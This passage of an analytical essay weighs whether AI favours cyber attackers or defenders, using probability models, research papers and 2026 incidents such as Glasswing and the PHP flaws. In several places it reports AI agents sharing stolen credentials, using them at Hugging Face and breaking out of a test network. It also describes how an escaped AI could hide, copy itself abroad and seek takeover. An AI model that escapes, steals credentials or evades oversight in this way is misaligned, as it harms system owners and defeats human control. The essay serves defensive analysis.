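Lohn also assumes that attackers don't share what they learn, since defenders might be listening, and that catching one attacker reveals every layer it has broken. Copies of one AI have less reason to keep secrets from one another, and OpenAI's agents shared stolen credentials on a message board. If agents pool their discoveries, a defender who catches one may repair only what that agent broke while the others continue their attacks. But Lohn's model also doesn't account for how a repair prompted by one attacker can stop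 others.

Lohn has been less optimistic elsewhere. CSET's *Anthropic's AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025) summarises an article in which he warned that adaptive attackers operating at scale could break down layered defence. The two positions are compatible because the mathematics shows that layers can hold if they are varied, well monitored and numerous enough, and many organisations' defences meet none of these conditions.

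### The attackers' advantages

**Speed.** Mittelsteadt and colleagues write that a sophisticated operation against a well-protected target currently takes months to prepare, and that AI agents could greatly shorten this. They cite the security company Palo Alto Networks, which found that the fastest 25% of attacks in 2025 extracted data four times as fast as a year earlier.

The attacker's speed relative to the defender's matters most. In another of Lohn's models, layers of defense only delay the attacker, who gets past all *n* of them undetected with probability e^(−*λτn*), where *λ* is the rate of detection and *τ* is the time needed to pass a layer. With ten layers and *λτ* = 1, this probability is about one in 22,000. If both sides double their speed, it stays the same, although attackers can make more attempts in a given time. If only the attacker doubles its speed, the probability rises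 to about one in 150.

Some steps of an attack are hard to speed up. Attackers already automate their scans, a phishing email works only when someone reads it, and the network limits how quickly files can leave. Attackers often move slowly to avoid setting off alerts. Defenders can slow them further by limiting transfers, locking accounts or requiring a person to approve risky actions.

A defender has to protect every entrance because an attacker needs only one. This disadvantage grows when attempts are cheap, since attackers can then profit even if few succeed, as Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) point out in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*. If an attempt by an AI agent costs $2 and a success brings in $5,000, attacking is profitable as long as more than one attempt in 2,500 succeeds. A dentist's booking system or an old factory controller may then be worth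 attacking for the first time. A misaligned AI may not care about profit, but it would also benefit from being able to try so many targets cheaply.

**Defenders must obey the law.** A criminal or an escaped AI can run on stolen computers and pay its bills from hacked accounts. Barten and Martin (2025), in *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, argue that an aligned AI would not have this freedom because the people and organisations that control it are legally responsible for what it does. Its powers would depend on who ran it:

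| Who runs the defending AI | What it could do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Security company | Protect its clients' systems | It has few legal options outside those systems |
| Police | Act against an AI that breaks the law | It must wait for a crime and stay within the country |
| Army | Act abroad | It can't normally act against citizens, and may start a war |
| Security service | Operate secretly, at home or abroad | Discovery could escalate a conflict |

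The legal disadvantage is small when the attacker is on the defender's own network, where the defender can freely disconnect machines and close accounts. It is also small when the attacking AI's owner wants it stopped, as OpenAI did once it understood what its agents were doing. The disadvantage matters much more if an escaped model is running on a rented server abroad. The victim would have to persuade the hosting company or a foreign court to act, and the model might copy itself elsewhere in the meantime. If an AI gained power entirely through legal purchases and persuasion, the police would have no grounds to stop it.

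Obeying the law also gives defenders some advantages over an escaped AI. Barten and Martin note that defenders may have legitimate money, staff, public credibility and the cooperation of the authorities. For example, a bank will freeze a suspicious account if the police request it.

Some AI safety researchers argue more broadly that an out-of-control AI would have advantages over a well-behaved one. The out-of-control AI could lie, steal and cause blackouts or epidemics, while the well-behaved AI would have to protect people from all of these without doing any of them. The out-of-control AI also wouldn't need to wait for governments and companies with different goals to agree on a plan. And if nobody had yet learned to align AI that capable, there would be no aligned AI of equal ability to oppose it.

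These advantages are real but can be overstated. People who catch an AI stealing will try to cut off its money, computers and allies, so bad behaviour weakens its position once it becomes known. Several out-of-control AIs might also have conflicting goals. How much the asymmetry matters therefore depends partly on how long an AI could hide what it was doing.

### Does losing one domain lose everything?

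Barten and Martin propose a "single domain theorem", which holds that the whole defence fails if attackers can win in one domain, such as hacking or biological weapons, and winning there is enough for a takeover. They use it to qualify the Swiss cheese model described earlier. Excellent cyberdefences, for example, do not cover holes in the defences against a pathogen.

The theorem is true almost by definition, because it assumes that victory in the domain is enough. The hard question is whether any such domain exists, and some arithmetic shows how much depends on the answer. Suppose there are five domains, and the defence in each has an independent 95% chance of holding. If losing one domain is fatal, society survives with probability

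0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77.

If an AI has to win in at least two, the probability is

0.95⁵ + 5 × 0.05 × 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.98.

The domains are also less separate than the theorem suggests. An AI that designed a deadly pathogen would still need someone to make and release it. It might have to deceive a laboratory, get an order past a DNA company's screening and pay for equipment, and each step would expose it to different defences. An epidemic that killed millions would be a catastrophe, but it would not automatically put the AI in charge, particularly if the AI still needed people to run power stations and make computer chips.

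The theorem is most useful for deciding where to spend money. If losing either domain is fatal and biological defences have an 80% chance of holding, perfect cyberdefence can't raise the overall chance of survival above 80%. A government in that position should probably put additional money into biological defences.

### The defenders' advantages

Defenders can get strong models before attackers. Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe Project Glasswing, in which managed access to powerful models slows the spread of dangerous hacking skills while AI looks for flaws in important digital infrastructure. In the model of software flaws, a head start lets defenders find and fix flaws before attackers with similar tools begin looking.

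The head start helps defenders only to the extent that they can use it to fix flaws. Suppose a new model finds 1,000 flaws in a project whose maintainers can fix 50 a month, and attackers get an equally good model after six months. By then, the maintainers will have fixed 300 flaws, with 700 remaining. The delay before attackers catch up can be short. Mittelsteadt and colleagues report that in April 2026, the open-weight model GLM-5.1 scored higher than Claude 4.6 on a test of analysing software flaws.

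A company also knows its own systems. It can read the private source code, check which machines hold valuable data and rehearse attacks without the risk of being caught. Zhuo and colleagues want defenders to go further and develop AI agents that attack, because defenders can guard against flaws more easily if they can predict how attackers will combine them. They would restrict such agents to audited test networks and use the findings to train purely defensive agents. This conflicts with Hendrycks and Mazeika's preference for research that is clearly defensive. Both positions have merit, because realistic rehearsals need capable attackers and OpenAI's agents broke out of this kind of test.

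### Proving that software has no flaws of a certain kind

Formal verification can rule out a whole class of flaws, whereas finding flaws one at a time always leaves some doubt about what remains. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, this reduces *N* to zero for that class, so it no longer matters whether attackers or defenders are better at finding such flaws.

The usual way to look for crashes is fuzzing, in which a program feeds software huge numbers of varied inputs. Fuzzing can't try every possible input, but a proof can cover them all. Even an eight-byte input has 2⁶⁴ possible values, which would take about 585,000 years to test at a million per second.

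Such proofs used to take an enormous amount of work. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, Claude turned existing fuzz tests into precise mathematical statements. It then proved that 239 entry points, the places where other software calls a library, would not cause a crash under stated conditions.

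A separate program, Rocq, checked the proofs. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that a model whose proof fails such a check can try again.

Trying to prove that the code was safe also exposed flaws in it. RBC-Ukraine reports that one flaw, in image-decoding software, appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than 2 gigabytes of memory, so fuzzing could easily miss it for years. Another was in libexpat, a popular library for reading XML files. Claude repaired flaws it found and wrote new proofs for the repaired code.

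The proofs cover only programs that do one thing at a time, on RISC-V processors, in a simplified model of Linux. Most servers use other processors, and a proof about code compiled for one design doesn't apply to code compiled for another. A program that can't crash may still give the wrong person access. OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials at Hugging Face, and ruling out memory errors doesn't stop someone from logging in with valid credentials.

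Even so, this is probably the best technical reason to expect AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, because attackers can't find flaws that don't exist, however powerful their search. How soon this matters will depend on how quickly the method can cover ordinary processors, larger programs and properties other than crashes.

### What happened in 2026

Finding flaws is not enough if few of them get fixed. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of AI-found flaws, and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. The share fixed is therefore about 4%, far below the half that defenders need in the simple model.

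The situation is probably better than that, because some reports were recent and maintainers may have fixed flaws that the ledger did not yet mark as fixed. An unfixed flaw also does no harm until an attacker finds it, though this becomes more likely as attackers get similar tools. Still, the gap suggests that the main shortage is now of people to check, repair and release software. Mittelsteadt and colleagues give the example of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. Programs that pay for reports of flaws received a flood of false AI-written reports in 2025, but by 2026 curl was getting more reports of real flaws than before AI, and its developers can't simply ignore those.

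Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that the year's total had passed 100,000 by mid-November, mostly because of AI, while the share that attackers exploited, as measured by VulnCheck, stayed near 1.4%. Because the total doubled, the number of exploited flaws also roughly doubled, from at most about 700 to 1,400, so attackers did not fall behind. The 2026 figures may still rise, because attackers can start using a flaw long after its publication.

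In October, researchers found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites. They found them in audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Word of the flaws leaked before most sites could prepare. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) says the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites because many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit the flaws before sites were fixed. Five days after the fixes came out, attacks had succeeded against a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK had found no reports of mass exploitation.

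This was a success for defenders, who found the flaws first and had fixes ready within days of the leak becoming a danger, but some organisations had to restrict their own services to stay safe. We can't tell from a single emergency what would happen if ten came in the same week. None of these figures separates human attackers from misaligned AI, so they measure the defences that both would face rather than the threat from either.

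### Why biology and politics may be different

The best evidence on this question comes from cybersecurity, but cybersecurity is an unusual case. In *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) expects AI to affect the balance more directly in cybersecurity than in other fields because AI and cybersecurity are both digital. In *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) argue that the same AI system can favour attackers in one field and defenders in another.

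Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defenders to benefit eventually if they can cover every point of attack and full cover nearly always works. They doubt that this is possible for missile defence. Suppose an attacker fires ten missiles at a ship, the ship fires two interceptors at each missile, and each interceptor has a 70% chance of hitting. On average, 10 × 0.3² = 0.9 missiles get through. If both sides double their numbers, 1.8 get through, and further spending by both makes things worse for the ship.

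Barten and Martin leave attacks with pathogens to future work. Vaccines seem to resemble interceptors, because each new pathogen may need its own vaccine and some vaccines will fail or arrive late. Clean indoor air is more like a wall, since it works against many airborne pathogens at once. Barten and Martin rate the current balance in biology as strongly favouring attackers, though they call their ratings speculative.

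A software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, but a vaccine takes far longer to make and distribute, and people may refuse it. But attackers also face obstacles in biology that they don't face in software. They can't make thousands of attempts an hour, and they have to obtain materials and do physical work, which gives DNA suppliers and the police more time to notice. The 32-step calculation might apply here too, but nobody has comparable data on how often defenders would detect each step.

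Political manipulation is even harder to fit into the model. Corsi and colleagues point out that deepfakes are fairly easy to produce, while detecting and countering them requires many organisations to cooperate. There is also no agreed equivalent of an intrusion. A login with a stolen password is plainly unauthorised, but an AI that persuades voters with true, carefully chosen arguments may be doing something people are entitled to do. A government that tried to block every suspicious argument would itself threaten free debate, even though blocking suspicious activity can work well on a computer network.
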